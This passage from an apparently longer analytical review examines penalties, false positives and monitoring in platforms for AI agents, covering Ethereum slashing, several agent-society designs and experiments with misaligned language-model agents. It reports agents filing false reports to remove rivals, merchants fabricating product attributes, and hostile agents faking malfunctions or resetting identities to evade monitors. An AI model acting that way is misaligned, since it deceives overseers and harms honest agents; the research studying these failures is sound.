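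However, a platform can make fewer mistakes and still leave more of them uncorrected. Suppose human moderators wrongly ban 1,000 users and AI wrongly bans 870, and all of them appeal. If an independent reviewer corrects 80% of the human moderators' wrongful bans, 200 users remain banned. If a reviewer that shares half of the AI's errors corrects 40% of the AI's wrongful bans, 522 remain banned. These correction rates are assumptions from the earlier discussion of shared errors, and Meta's actual rates could be better or worse.

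Automated systems can also fail for many users at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug very briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025. The report also announced that the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's decisions, would examine for the first time how the company disables accounts.

The developer who briefly lost his Google account in November 2026 was trying to complete an identity check when the system banned him. Millions of people saw his post about the ban, and an employee of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publicly promised to fix the problem. Sharma points out that most people in the developer's position have only the appeal form. Publicity can correct a mistake, but it favours users with a large audience, who are no more likely to be innocent than anyone else.

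A second complaint that weekend was about how far a sanction spreads. Another developer said Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended him from YouTube's revenue programme. He argued that Google should block only the service where the problem arose. Google said this was already its standard approach to misuse of Gemini and Antigravity, with a warning first, and that it would let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. A text message is an easy way to get evidence that an account's owner still controls it, and it can resolve a suspected hijacking without a reviewer.

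### Slashing on Ethereum

Some systems, such as Ethereum, impose severe penalties automatically, without review or appeal, and few people object. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain without a central owner. The computers that propose and vote on new entries are called validators. Each must deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and signs every proposal and vote with a secret key.

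A validator commits a punishable offence if it signs two different blocks for the same position in the ledger, or casts two votes that contradict each other in ways the rules define. Anyone who finds two such messages can submit them, and every other validator can check the signatures. The network then removes the offender and destroys part of its deposit, which is called slashing. Under the rules in force since an upgrade in May 2025, the loss is approximately

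deposit × [1/4096 + min(1, 3*f*)],

where *f* is the share of all deposited ether that belongs to validators slashed within about 18 days before or after. An offender also pays some smaller penalties while it waits to withdraw what is left.

| Share of all deposits slashed in the same period | Loss from a deposit of 32 ether |
|---|---|
| One validator | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 9.6 |
| One-third or more | 32 |

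An isolated fault is usually an accident, such as an operator starting a backup machine while the first is still running with the same key, and it does little damage. The network can confirm two conflicting histories only if validators with at least a third of the deposits sign contradictory votes, and at that level they lose their entire deposits. The penalty therefore rises with the number of validators at fault together, whereas Google's rises with a single advertiser's record of violations.

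The fixed part of the penalty used to be one ether for a deposit of 32. Ethereum's developers cut it partly because they wanted operators to merge many small validators into a few large ones, and the risk discouraged this. Penalizing accidents can therefore discourage useful behaviour even when the evidence is nearly perfect.

Harsh penalties are acceptable here because nobody can forge a validator's signature without its key, so a validator that never signs conflicting messages is almost impossible to convict. If the false positive rate in the running example were one in a million instead of 2%, expulsion, a penalty of 20 units, would deter honest agents from only 0.002% of their useful acts. The platform could raise the penalty to 10,000 units before honest agents withheld 1% of those acts. In Kaplow's terms, the likelihood ratio is so high that the threshold hardly matters.

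Even on Ethereum, the proof shows only that a key signed two messages, not whether the operator was careless or malicious, or whether a thief had the key. Penalties are much milder when the network cannot distinguish a fault from bad luck. A validator that goes offline may have a broken connection, so it loses only about as much as it would have earned, unless so many validators are offline that the network can no longer confirm new entries.

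Some misconduct by AI agents would leave similar proof. An agent might sign two contracts that each promise the same exclusive item, or sign a payment above a limit its operator has signed. A platform could punish these acts automatically and severely if agents keep their keys safe. Most misconduct cannot be proved this way, because whether an advertisement is misleading, a review is dishonest or a burst of messages is spam depends on context and on what the words mean. A signed log can prove that an agent sent a message, but someone still has to judge whether the message broke a rule.

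Raising penalties when many agents offend at once also depends on this kind of proof. Each slashing on Ethereum shows that a key signed conflicting messages, even when a hundred happen simultaneously. If a platform's fallible monitor flags a hundred agents at once, the cause may be a coordinated attack or a bug like Meta's. A platform that copied Ethereum's rule would therefore punish honest agents most severely when its monitor failed.

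## Proposed designs for agent societies and their simulations

Most violations leave no proof as clear as two conflicting signatures, so designers of agent societies have turned to milder penalties, temporary freezes, human review and deposits. The idea predates language models. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatization of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organizing Institutions*, turned Ostrom's principles into formal rules that software agents can execute. Designs from 2025 and 2026 add measures for agents that may have no memory, run as many copies or change their names. Few of these measures have been tested, and simulations so far show little about how many honest agents each one spares from wrongful punishment.

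### Telling broken agents from hostile ones

Johnson's protocol governs a shared knowledge base that agents write and review. An agent that submits duplicates or votes erratically may have a bug rather than hostile intent, so Johnson looks at the pattern of its errors. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that depend on the quality of the material, such as approving bad entries and rejecting good ones, suggest hostility.

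A malfunctioning agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Its operator can also start the quarantine by reporting the fault. A hostile agent faces escalating penalties, which weigh coordinated voting more heavily than poor content.

This test could misclassify both hostile and honest agents. A hostile agent could add random errors to look broken and receive the milder treatment until the quarantine deadline. An honest agent with a consistent blind spot makes systematic errors, which look hostile. The second problem is likely among language models because copies of a model tend to share its blind spots.

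In Johnson's design, agents with a good reputation can dispute entries that the community has already accepted. Reviewers who took no part in the first decision hear the dispute, and removing an entry takes a stronger vote than accepting it did. Johnson limits how many disputes an entry can face and how many an agent can file in a given period, so that agents can't wear down rivals with repeated challenges. An author whose entry was removed can resubmit it after a waiting period, with new evidence or a substantial revision.

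Johnson gives contributors extra reputation when their entries survive a dispute, to counter the "safe contribution trap". Suppose the penalty for losing a dispute is 5 points and reviewers wrongly remove 20% of disputed good entries. A bonus of 1.25 points offsets the expected loss on a good entry, because 0.80 × 1.25 = 0.20 × 5. If 30% of bad entries also survive, the author of a bad entry still expects to lose about 3.1 points per dispute. The bonus therefore encourages sound but controversial work and does little to encourage poor work.

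Two agents could exploit the bonus by staging hopeless disputes against each other. Johnson suggests capping the bonus, and also penalises anyone who files a dispute that fails. That penalty itself discourages disputes, since a reviewer who is only fairly sure that an entry is wrong may leave it alone.

### A simulation that never reached the sanctions

Johnson simulated 100 scripted agents over 500 rounds, with 30 runs for each of two populations. In the first, 40% of the agents were honest and 10% malicious; in the second, 25% were honest and 20% malicious. The rest were lazy, broken, sycophantic or opportunistic. Under the protocol, 82.6% of accepted entries were good in the first population and 80.7% in the second, compared with 79.1% and 74.0% under a simple majority vote. Of the individual measures, hiding votes until everyone had voted helped most, adding more than eight percentage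 points.

The simulation did not test the graduated sanctions, because no agent in any run committed enough violations to receive even the first one. Johnson suggests that misbehaving agents may have lost their voting weight before they reached that point, or that the thresholds were too lenient.

Johnson nevertheless argues informally that the protocol limits the share of honest and broken agents that receive serious sanctions, but does not quantify the limit. The results list false positive rates of 3.3% and 6.8%, which conflicts with the statement that no sanction occurred. The same rates appear in the runs with sanctions switched off, so they cannot measure how often innocent agents are sanctioned.

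Johnson counts violations over a wide window of 50 rounds and expects this to protect agents that make occasional errors, but this also looks doubtful. If the number of violations required stays fixed, a wider window puts these agents at greater risk, because chance errors have longer to add up. A wide window protects honest agents only if the required number rises with it.

The simulation did apply one penalty, the loss of reputation. An agent's score rises when its vote matches the final decision and falls when it does not, and agents with higher scores have more influence. This sanction is small, reversible and automatic. But it also penalises an honest agent that is right when the majority is wrong, which gives agents a reason to conform.

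### Freezes and reputation in AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy of agents with different owners on a public blockchain. Agents vote on the rules for each task, software enforces them, and a panel of at least five people rules on suspected violations. Penalties fall on the agent's human owner, who can lose a deposit.

An automated monitor applies the same limits to every agent. It freezes a task if the agent makes more than 40 tool calls, if the task generates more than 120 messages, or if the agent's behaviour differs from its usual pattern by more than two standard deviations. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of an honest agent's tasks would cross this last limit by chance, close to the 2% false positive rate in the running example. An agent that tries a new kind of work would cross it more often, so the monitor could also discourage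 agents from trying new things.

Several freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop, but agents with better reputations are allowed more freezes. Each agent is allowed 3, plus a bonus of up to 3 that is proportional to its reputation score and rounded down. Scores range from 0 to 1,000, and new agents start at 500.

The table applies the monitor from the running example to an agent that attempts 50 tasks within the 20 minutes. It assumes that a freeze stops only the affected task and that the panel has not yet ruled on any of them.

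| Reputation | Freezes that trigger a stop | Honest agents stopped | Harmful tasks missed before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–333 | 3 | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| 334–666 | 4 | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 667–999 | 5 | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.05% | 4.0 |

The extra allowance protects established honest agents at a small cost, as long as harmful agents cannot easily build up a good reputation first.

A freeze no longer counts towards an emergency stop if the panel finds that it was a mistake. Any platform with graduated sanctions could copy this simple way to keep errors from increasing an innocent agent's penalties. But a freeze counts from the moment it happens, so an agent that the monitor wrongly freezes four times in 20 minutes will probably face an emergency stop before anyone has looked at the first case. A platform could avoid this by reviewing cases faster or by counting only the freezes that a reviewer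 has confirmed, though the second option would give harmful agents more time.

Ruan and Zhang plan to test the design on 200 agents over 200 rounds, adding 15 hostile agents halfway through, but had not chosen a language model at the time of writing. They predict that sanctions will appear early and then decline as owners correct their agents. Sanctions could also decline because agents become timid, so a decline would support the design only if the agents' output did not fall.

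### Circuit breakers

Some dangers come from many agents acting at once, as when automated traders drive a market into a crash. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt activity when a measure of risk passes a threshold. A sudden jump in transactions between agents might trigger one. The mildest responses are higher transaction costs or rate limits for the fastest agents, and the most severe is a pause on all non-essential activity. Normal operation resumes once someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

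In the running example, pausing everyone for one round loses 980 × 0.5 = 490 units of honest work. A charge of 0.1 on every act would lose about 5 units if nothing else deterred honest agents, because they would skip only their least valuable acts. The charge would stop spam, where each message earns almost nothing, but not theft. A pause stops both, and is worthwhile if it prevents more than 490 units of harm.

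A general pause sanctions agents without accusing any of them, so no individual agent has a case to appeal. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to be able to resume safely if the pause proves unwarranted, but resuming does not replace the lost work.

They also recommend keeping some thresholds secret, because capable agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy may increase chilling, since honest agents that don't know where a threshold is have to stay further away from it. A platform could reduce this effect by publishing the rules of conduct and hiding only the signals it uses to detect violations.

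### Tests of freezing and auditing

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tests some of these measures in a simulation called SWARM. SWARM estimates the probability that each interaction is harmful, rather than labelling it safe or unsafe. Toxicity is the average of this probability across accepted interactions. A circuit breaker freezes any agent whose own toxicity passes a threshold.

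The table shows the effect of that threshold, averaged over five runs, in a population of three honest agents and four opportunistic, deceptive or adversarial ones. Welfare is the agents' total payoff.

| Freeze an agent when its toxicity exceeds | Toxicity of accepted interactions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
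| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The best threshold for safety was 0.35, which reduced toxicity by about 8% and welfare by 26% compared with the most lenient setting. The strictest threshold cut welfare by 74% and made toxicity slightly worse, probably because it froze honest agents too. SWARM assigns a 12% probability of harm even to an interaction with the highest score on every measure, and about 30% to a typical one, so ordinary conduct can easily exceed a 20% limit.

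The welfare figures overstate the loss from freezing because they leave out harm to outsiders. With this scenario's payoffs, an average accepted interaction earns the agents about 1.3 units and harms outsiders by about 0.9, so preventing it loses society only 0.4.

Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without making interactions safer than in an ungoverned baseline. That comparison is weak because the baseline had no adversarial agent and fewer opportunistic ones, so strict governance may have offset the effect of worse participants. The table above is better evidence because only the threshold varies.

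In another scenario, four of the eight agents were honest, but freezes accumulated after an early phase of exploitation until the safety measures had shut down all trade. The later rounds had no interactions.

Raising the share of audited interactions from zero to half left toxicity at about 0.30 and lowered welfare by 5%. This is weak evidence about auditing real agents, because most of the simulated ones followed fixed scripts and could not change their behaviour to avoid a penalty. For the same reason, the simulation could not produce chilling, in which agents avoid legitimate actions for fear of punishment. In a companion simulation that charged agents for harm to others, an adaptive standard for accepting interactions cut toxicity by 34% and more than doubled welfare.

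SWARM also includes staking, in which agents put down a deposit that they lose if they break the rules. Aiersilan and Savitt varied five other measures in their main experiments but not the size of the deposit.

### Containing agents without memory

A past fine cannot deter an agent that keeps no memory between tasks, so Johnson treats sanctions on such agents as containment. The platform has to enforce each restriction, which works by limiting what the agent can do.

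Intermediate penalties can slow a harmful agent without reducing the number of harmful acts it commits before a ban. Suppose a platform in the running example warns an agent on its first flag, halves its speed on the second, suspends it for ten rounds on the third and bans it on the fourth. A harmful agent that never changes its behaviour commits an average of 4 / 0.60 ≈ 6.7 harmful acts before the ban, the same number as if the first three flags carried no penalty. The earlier penalties only spread those acts over about 20 rounds instead of seven.

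The extra time gives the operator a chance to repair the agent. If the operator needs ten rounds to respond to the first warning, the repair arrives during the suspension, after about five harmful acts, and the platform never has to ban the agent. If nobody responds, the warning and the speed limit achieve very little.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes a form of exclusion that limits harm more from the start. The platform first confines a suspected agent to low-value transactions with a limited set of partners, then removes it for a fixed period, and finally bans it. The severity can rise with repeated violations or stronger evidence. The initial confinement suits an agent without memory because it reduces both the harm per act and the number of acts per round.

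A platform can also make up for agents' lack of memory. Johnson proposes publishing the rules and each agent's current standing in machine-readable form, and holding agents and operators responsible for checking them. An agent that checks its standing before every task can respond to past sanctions without remembering them, which restores both deterrence and the chilling effect that comes with it.

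### When the operator is the one who responds

Johnson's design notifies the operator at the higher levels of sanction, so that the operator can pause the agent, fix the problem and resume. Ruan and Zhang's design goes further and makes the owner pay. Both assume that the platform can find the operator and that the operator controls the agent's behaviour. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that the second assumption can fail, and that organisations may then be punished for conduct that emerged between agents and that nobody programmed.

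Who can respond also depends on the setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can fix or stop any of them. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. The open internet has no central authority, so a victim may have nobody to complain to.

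A platform that holds an operator responsible for its agents can combine the evidence from all of them. If an operator has 50 honest agents that each act once per round, the monitor in the running example raises about 10 flags in ten rounds, and rarely more than 16. If five of the 50 are harmful, it raises about 39. The platform can therefore recognise a problem within ten rounds, even though a single flag against any one agent proves little.

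However, the platform has to compare rates of flags rather than totals. An honest operator with 50 agents receives an average of one false flag per round, so a rule that punished operators on their third flag would catch every large operator within days or minutes. Combining evidence also magnifies any consistent error. If the monitor wrongly flags this operator's model 4% of the time instead of 2%, it raises about 20 flags in ten rounds instead of 10, which makes an honest operator look suspicious.

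### Identity reset and the price of a new name

An identity reset makes all of these records useless. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of a developer who changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and redeploys it as a new version. Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent.

An agent that can freely take new names loses nothing from the early steps of a penalty ladder. If the platform bans agents on their fourth flag, a harmful agent can abandon its name after the third. It then commits on average five harmful acts per name and about 50 in 50 rounds, compared with 6.7 in total if it keeps one name until it is banned.

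Charging for each new name can restore deterrence. In the original example, immediate expulsion deterred harmful acts that gained less than 12. The table shows what the platform would have to charge to deter the same acts by an agent that keeps replacing its name.

| Flags an agent can collect before it needs a new name | Harmful acts per name | Charge needed | Rounds of ordinary work to earn it |
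|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 60 | 120 |

The charge is 20 per flag in every row, so an honest agent that keeps working and buys a new name whenever it runs out of flags pays 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 per act in the long run. This equals the expected penalty under immediate expulsion. Cheap names therefore cancel the main advantage of graduated sanctions, and a larger allowance of flags only makes joining more expensive.

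Letting flags expire restores the advantage. If an agent needs a new name only after three flags within a ten-round block, about 4 of the 980 honest agents need one in 50 rounds, and replacing names costs an average of about 0.25 per honest agent over that period. A harmful agent that acts in every round still needs a new name after about five acts, although one that offends slowly can avoid paying. Honest newcomers still have to pay the initial charge of 60 because the platform can't tell them from returning offenders.

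*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds on earlier work, including a 2001 paper by Friedman and Resnick, that found reputation disciplines people less when they can easily change names. Economists call such replaceable names "cheap pseudonyms". In the paper's model, an agent with a good reputation attracts more business and earns a fee on the money it handles. At any point it can steal some of that money, lose its reputation and start again.

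Let *v* be the money the agent handles per period, θ the share it can steal and *f* its fee as a share of *v*. The platform requires a deposit of *d* times *v*, and each unit of deposit costs the agent *a* per period to keep locked up. Restarting costs *R*. Leaving aside future income and the cost of providing a good service, theft does not pay if

*d* > (θ − *f* − *R*/*v*) / (1 − *a*).

For example, suppose an agent handles 1,000 units, could steal all of them, earns a 5% fee and pays 1% per period on its deposit. If new names are free, the platform needs a deposit of about 960. If restarting under a new name costs 200, a deposit of about 758 is enough. The larger deposit costs an honest agent 9.6 per period out of its fee of 50, and the smaller one costs 7.6. A charge for new names therefore moves part of the burden from established agents to newcomers.

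The model does not include false accusations. If a monitor wrongly caused an honest agent to lose its deposit of 758 in 2% of periods, the agent would lose a further 15 per period on average, about twice the cost of locking up the money. A platform that relies on deposits therefore needs either strong evidence before it takes one or an appeals process that can return it.

Gatta and colleagues also find that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting, because customers entrust the agent with more money. This matters for AgentCity, which allows the agents with the best reputations the most freezes. A good record is evidence of honesty, but these agents may also be able to steal the most, so a platform should probably limit the value at risk even for agents it trusts.

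They also find that, other things being equal, cheating is more attractive if an established agent keeps part of its old reputation afterwards than if it has to start from nothing. But an innocent agent's exclusion can be reversed only if its record is kept. A platform can deter cheating and still reverse mistaken exclusions by suspending an agent's record when it excludes the agent and deleting the record only after the time for an appeal has passed.

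Deposits also favour wealthy operators. For a high-risk project worth $100,000, Ruan and Zhang calculate that an honest agent would have to lock up about $376,000. The deposit would cost only about $103 a day at a 10% annual cost of capital, but an operator without the capital cannot take part. Ruan and Zhang suggest that small operators could pool their deposits.

In AgentCity's published code, an agent that leaves voluntarily gets its joining deposit back, and the system deletes its reputation. If it registers again, it starts at the neutral score of 500. An agent with a score below 500 would therefore gain by leaving and returning, unless the platform also keeps a record of the agent's owner.

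Probation avoids an upfront payment. In Johnson's protocol, newcomers have the minimum voting weight, cannot review or dispute other agents' work, and submit contributions to a queue with closer checks. These restrictions limit the harm a new identity can do and make it less valuable. However, an honest newcomer in the running example still loses 20 units by earning half the usual income for 80 rounds. Johnson also concedes that an attacker who creates thousands of agents could outvote established ones, even if each has very little weight.

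Tying every agent to a verified legal owner would make most of these charges unnecessary, because a new agent would inherit its owner's record. Tomašev and colleagues would require this link for entry, including for agents created by other agents. Existing infrastructure does not require it. ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record of feedback, but Gatta and colleagues point out that the identifier need not lead to a real person or company. Requiring verification would exclude honest operators who cannot prove their identity or have good reason to stay anonymous. A mistaken sanction could also follow an owner to every agent that owner runs.

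## Language-model experiments on evidence and reporting

A platform that acts on agents' reports about one another has to decide which reports to believe, since agents gain when a competitor is removed. Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of deciding in populations where half of the language-model agents were misaligned. The most dependable method gave less weight to agents whose earlier reports had been wrong, without removing them for those mistakes.

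### Three competitive environments

In the first environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the winner. In the third, up to 20 fishing agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish per round, and if fewer than 100 remain, the fishery collapses and nobody earns any more. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. A run lasts up to 15 rounds.

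The misaligned agents came in four versions. One was Qwen3-Next-80B fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. The other three behaved badly because of their prompts. The first prompt told agents to win at all costs, the second hinted that they could use the platform's enforcement to remove competitors, and the third openly told them to do so with false reports. Three environments and four versions make 12 settings, and the results for each are averages over eight random seeds.

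Fine-tuned agents sometimes stated their motive for reporting, as when one in the advertising environment decided to report Agent 58 because it sold a directly competing product. In the fishery, however, most of the fine-tuned agents' reports were accurate. Advertisers gain when any rival is removed, honest or not, whereas fishing agents gain most when those who overfish are removed. Agents prompted to win at all costs did not distinguish overfishers from others, and when the platform acted on every report, they eliminated most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

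### Five ways to treat a report

Under the simplest mechanism, the platform removes any agent that is reported. The second mechanism adds a verifier, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, which reads the reporter's reason and the target's visible actions over the last three rounds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The platform removes the target only if the score is 1. This mechanism does not penalize false reports, so an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round.

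The third mechanism, which Ye and Steinhardt call Backfire, removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. The fourth keeps the reporter but tracks its reliability:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier confirmed and *f* the number it rejected. This is a Bayesian estimate of how often the agent's reports are valid, and it treats a newcomer as if it had already filed two valid reports and one invalid one. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the target, and the platform calls the verifier only when that score reaches 2/3. A newcomer's reliability is exactly 2/3, so a single report from it is enough.

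The fifth mechanism makes each rejected report count for more than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, which gives

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2).

The table applies both formulas to an agent with no confirmed reports.

| Rejected reports | Reliability, simple version | Reports needed to trigger a check | Reliability, escalating version | Reports needed to trigger a check |
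|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

An agent with one rejected report needs two confirmed reports to get back to 0.67 in the simple version and six in the escalating version. With three rejected reports, it needs six in the simple version and 36 in the escalating version.

Escalation is meant to stop an agent from hiding false reports among valid ones. In the simple version, an agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false and still end up at least as reliable as a newcomer by the system's measure. With escalating deductions, it can make only nine of them false.

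But over a long enough period, escalation also silences honest reporters. If the verifier rejects 10% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reliability falls to about 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000. Runs of 15 rounds are probably too short to reveal this problem. A platform could avoid it by letting old rejections expire, much as Radner's reviews give an agent a fresh start.

### Which mechanism worked best

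To score each mechanism, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of innocent agents removed over successive rounds. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. A mechanism that steadily removes violators three times as fast as innocent agents scores 3.

| Environment and misaligned agents | Removal on report | Verifier | Removal of false reporters | Reliability, simple | Reliability, escalating |
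|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, hinted to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
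| Chatbots, hinted to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hinted to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

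The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place in the other by 0.01. Its lowest score was 1.77. Removing false reporters scored highest in five settings, all with agents whose prompts encouraged false reports, because frequent liars are soon removed. But it also produced the lowest score in the table, 0.72, against fine-tuned chatbots, where removing agents at random would have worked better.

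Even a weak verifier improved on removal without any check in every setting but one, where both scored 0.92. In eight of the 12 settings, the escalating version also used less compute than checking every report, because the platform ignored many reports from unreliable agents.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the escalating version's score changed by as much as 0.8 in a single setting when Ye and Steinhardt reran it with four seeds instead of eight. All five mechanisms used the same seeds, so comparisons between them are somewhat more trustworthy than the individual scores.

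The scores do not show how many violators remained at the end. In some settings the escalating version removed violators more slowly than Backfire, which gave the violators more time to do harm. In the advertising environment where agents were told to win, both had removed about the same share of violators by the last round, but Backfire had removed about twice as many innocent agents as the escalating version.

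The high proportion of bad agents also makes these mechanisms look more accurate than they would be with fewer violators. If half the agents are violators and the platform removes them three times as fast as innocent ones, 75% of those it removes are guilty. With 20 violators among 1,000 agents, as in the running example, about 6% would be guilty. In practice the share would probably be higher, because a population with few misaligned agents would also produce fewer false reports.

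### Why removing mistaken reporters hurts honest agents

Backfire treats a rejected report as proof that the reporter did something wrong. But an honest agent can misjudge what it saw, and the verifier can reject an accurate report because the evidence is unclear.

Suppose the verifier confirms 70% of accurate reports and 10% of false ones. It then rejects 36% of the reports from an honest agent whose reports are 90% accurate, and three-quarters of those rejections are mistakes. It rejects 84% of the reports from a dishonest agent whose reports are 10% accurate. A rejection therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3, compared with 30 for a flag in the running example. Under Backfire, the honest agent has a 26% chance of surviving its first three reports.

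Reliability scores use the same weak evidence but accumulate it across reports. After ten reports, the honest agent might have six confirmed and four rejected, which gives it a reliability of 0.21 in the escalating version. The dishonest agent might have two confirmed and eight rejected, which gives it a reliability of 0.04. The platform would check a target after four reports from the honest agent, but only after 19 from the dishonest one.

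The platform removes neither agent when a report is rejected, so a reporter who makes an honest mistake loses only influence. It still removes innocent agents, but only when someone else reports them and the verifier wrongly finds them guilty. The loss of influence weakens enforcement, because the platform also gives less weight to an honest agent's report of a real violation.

The design of the chatbot environment may have made Backfire look worse. Agents there seldom reported anything at first, so Ye and Steinhardt reminded them every round to consider whether their last opponent had broken a rule. More reports from honest agents meant more chances for mistakes, and under Backfire each mistaken report could get the reporter removed.

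A penalty between these two is a deposit that the reporter loses if the report fails. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes this for agents that expose collusion, along with a reward for reports that prove correct, paid from the colluding agents' deposits. With the verifier described above, an honest agent would gain on average from reporting and a dishonest one would lose if the deposit is between about 0.2 and 1.8 times the reward. The minimum deposit would have to be higher if the dishonest agent also profits from a competitor's removal.

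Ye and Steinhardt tested only one penalty for breaking the rules, permanent removal. The escalation in their best mechanism applies to reporters' reliability, so it graduates the sanctions for false reporting, not for the violations being reported. They leave speed limits and temporary suspensions to future work, and expect such penalties to reduce the harm from mistakes but also weaken deterrence. Later experiments have tried escalating fines and suspensions.

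The experiment is also a weak test of whether false reporting can be deterred. The prompt warned agents that a report might get its target banned but did not mention any consequence for the reporter. Agents saw a list of banned agents each round without learning who had reported whom or which reports had failed. The better mechanisms therefore probably worked mainly by filtering out bad reports and removing bad agents.

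### Signed records in place of a verifier

Better evidence would reduce the need to judge reporters. In the simulated town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, signed records proved 92% of the reports, and witnesses proved 42%. This gap was largely built into the simulation, because the researchers based the witnesses' success rate on Australian crime statistics, while a report with a matching signed record always succeeded.

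The record also protected innocent agents from the dishonest host described earlier. When each of the three organisations kept its own copy and checked the others' entries, none of the host's 55 false reports succeeded, because they had no signed actions to match. This result depends on the record being secure, and the agents had no means of attacking it. Two of the three researchers also designed the protocol behind the record. Such a record, like Ethereum's signatures, could not settle whether an advertisement was deceptive, which the verifier in Ye and Steinhardt's study had to judge.

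Evidence is useful only if someone files a report. When agents had to walk to a police station, they reported 16% of crimes in the runs with witnesses and 4% in those with signed records. When they could report from anywhere, both figures rose to about 33%. Reporting was also risky, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported one. A platform that relies on reports should therefore make them easy to file and consider hiding reporters' names. If the names were also hidden from the platform itself, a deposit or reliability score would be harder to run.

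### A marketplace that forgives a few complaints

Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so complaints can be wrong without anyone lying. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a penalty designed for a platform that sees only these complaints and cannot check sellers' claims.

In one simulation, 30 language-model merchants write listings for products from real catalogues. A merchant can attract buyers by inventing attributes, such as by calling a product waterproof when it isn't. Even when instructed to be honest, the models had fabrication rates of 63–80% under competitive pressure.

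Each merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which affects how much it sells. Reputation recovers slightly every round and falls by a penalty

*P* = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate and *c* sets the overall strength. The term *τ* is the deadband, a level of complaints that the platform forgives as noise. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the deadband is about 7.5%. The term *λ*, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a high reputation, because buyers who trust a seller are less likely to notice and complain when it misleads them.

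With *c* set to 1, a seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. At a 15% complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.345, and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.21.

| Penalty | Sales kept by honest sellers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Proposed penalty, with the deadband | 100% |
| Proposed penalty, without the deadband | 89% |
| Strong constant penalty | 91% |
| Each of three standard reputation systems | 96% |

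The deadband saved honest sellers 11% of their sales. This result follows largely from the study's design, because its honest sellers never invent anything and their expected complaint rate is below the level that the platform forgives.

An honest seller is more likely to exceed the 7.5% limit by chance if it has few buyers. With a 5% risk of a mistaken complaint from each buyer, a seller with 100 buyers in a round would exceed the limit in about 13% of rounds, while one with 1,000 buyers would almost never do so. A platform could widen the deadband for sellers with few buyers, for the same reason that Rubinstein's allowance for bad luck is larger when a record is short.

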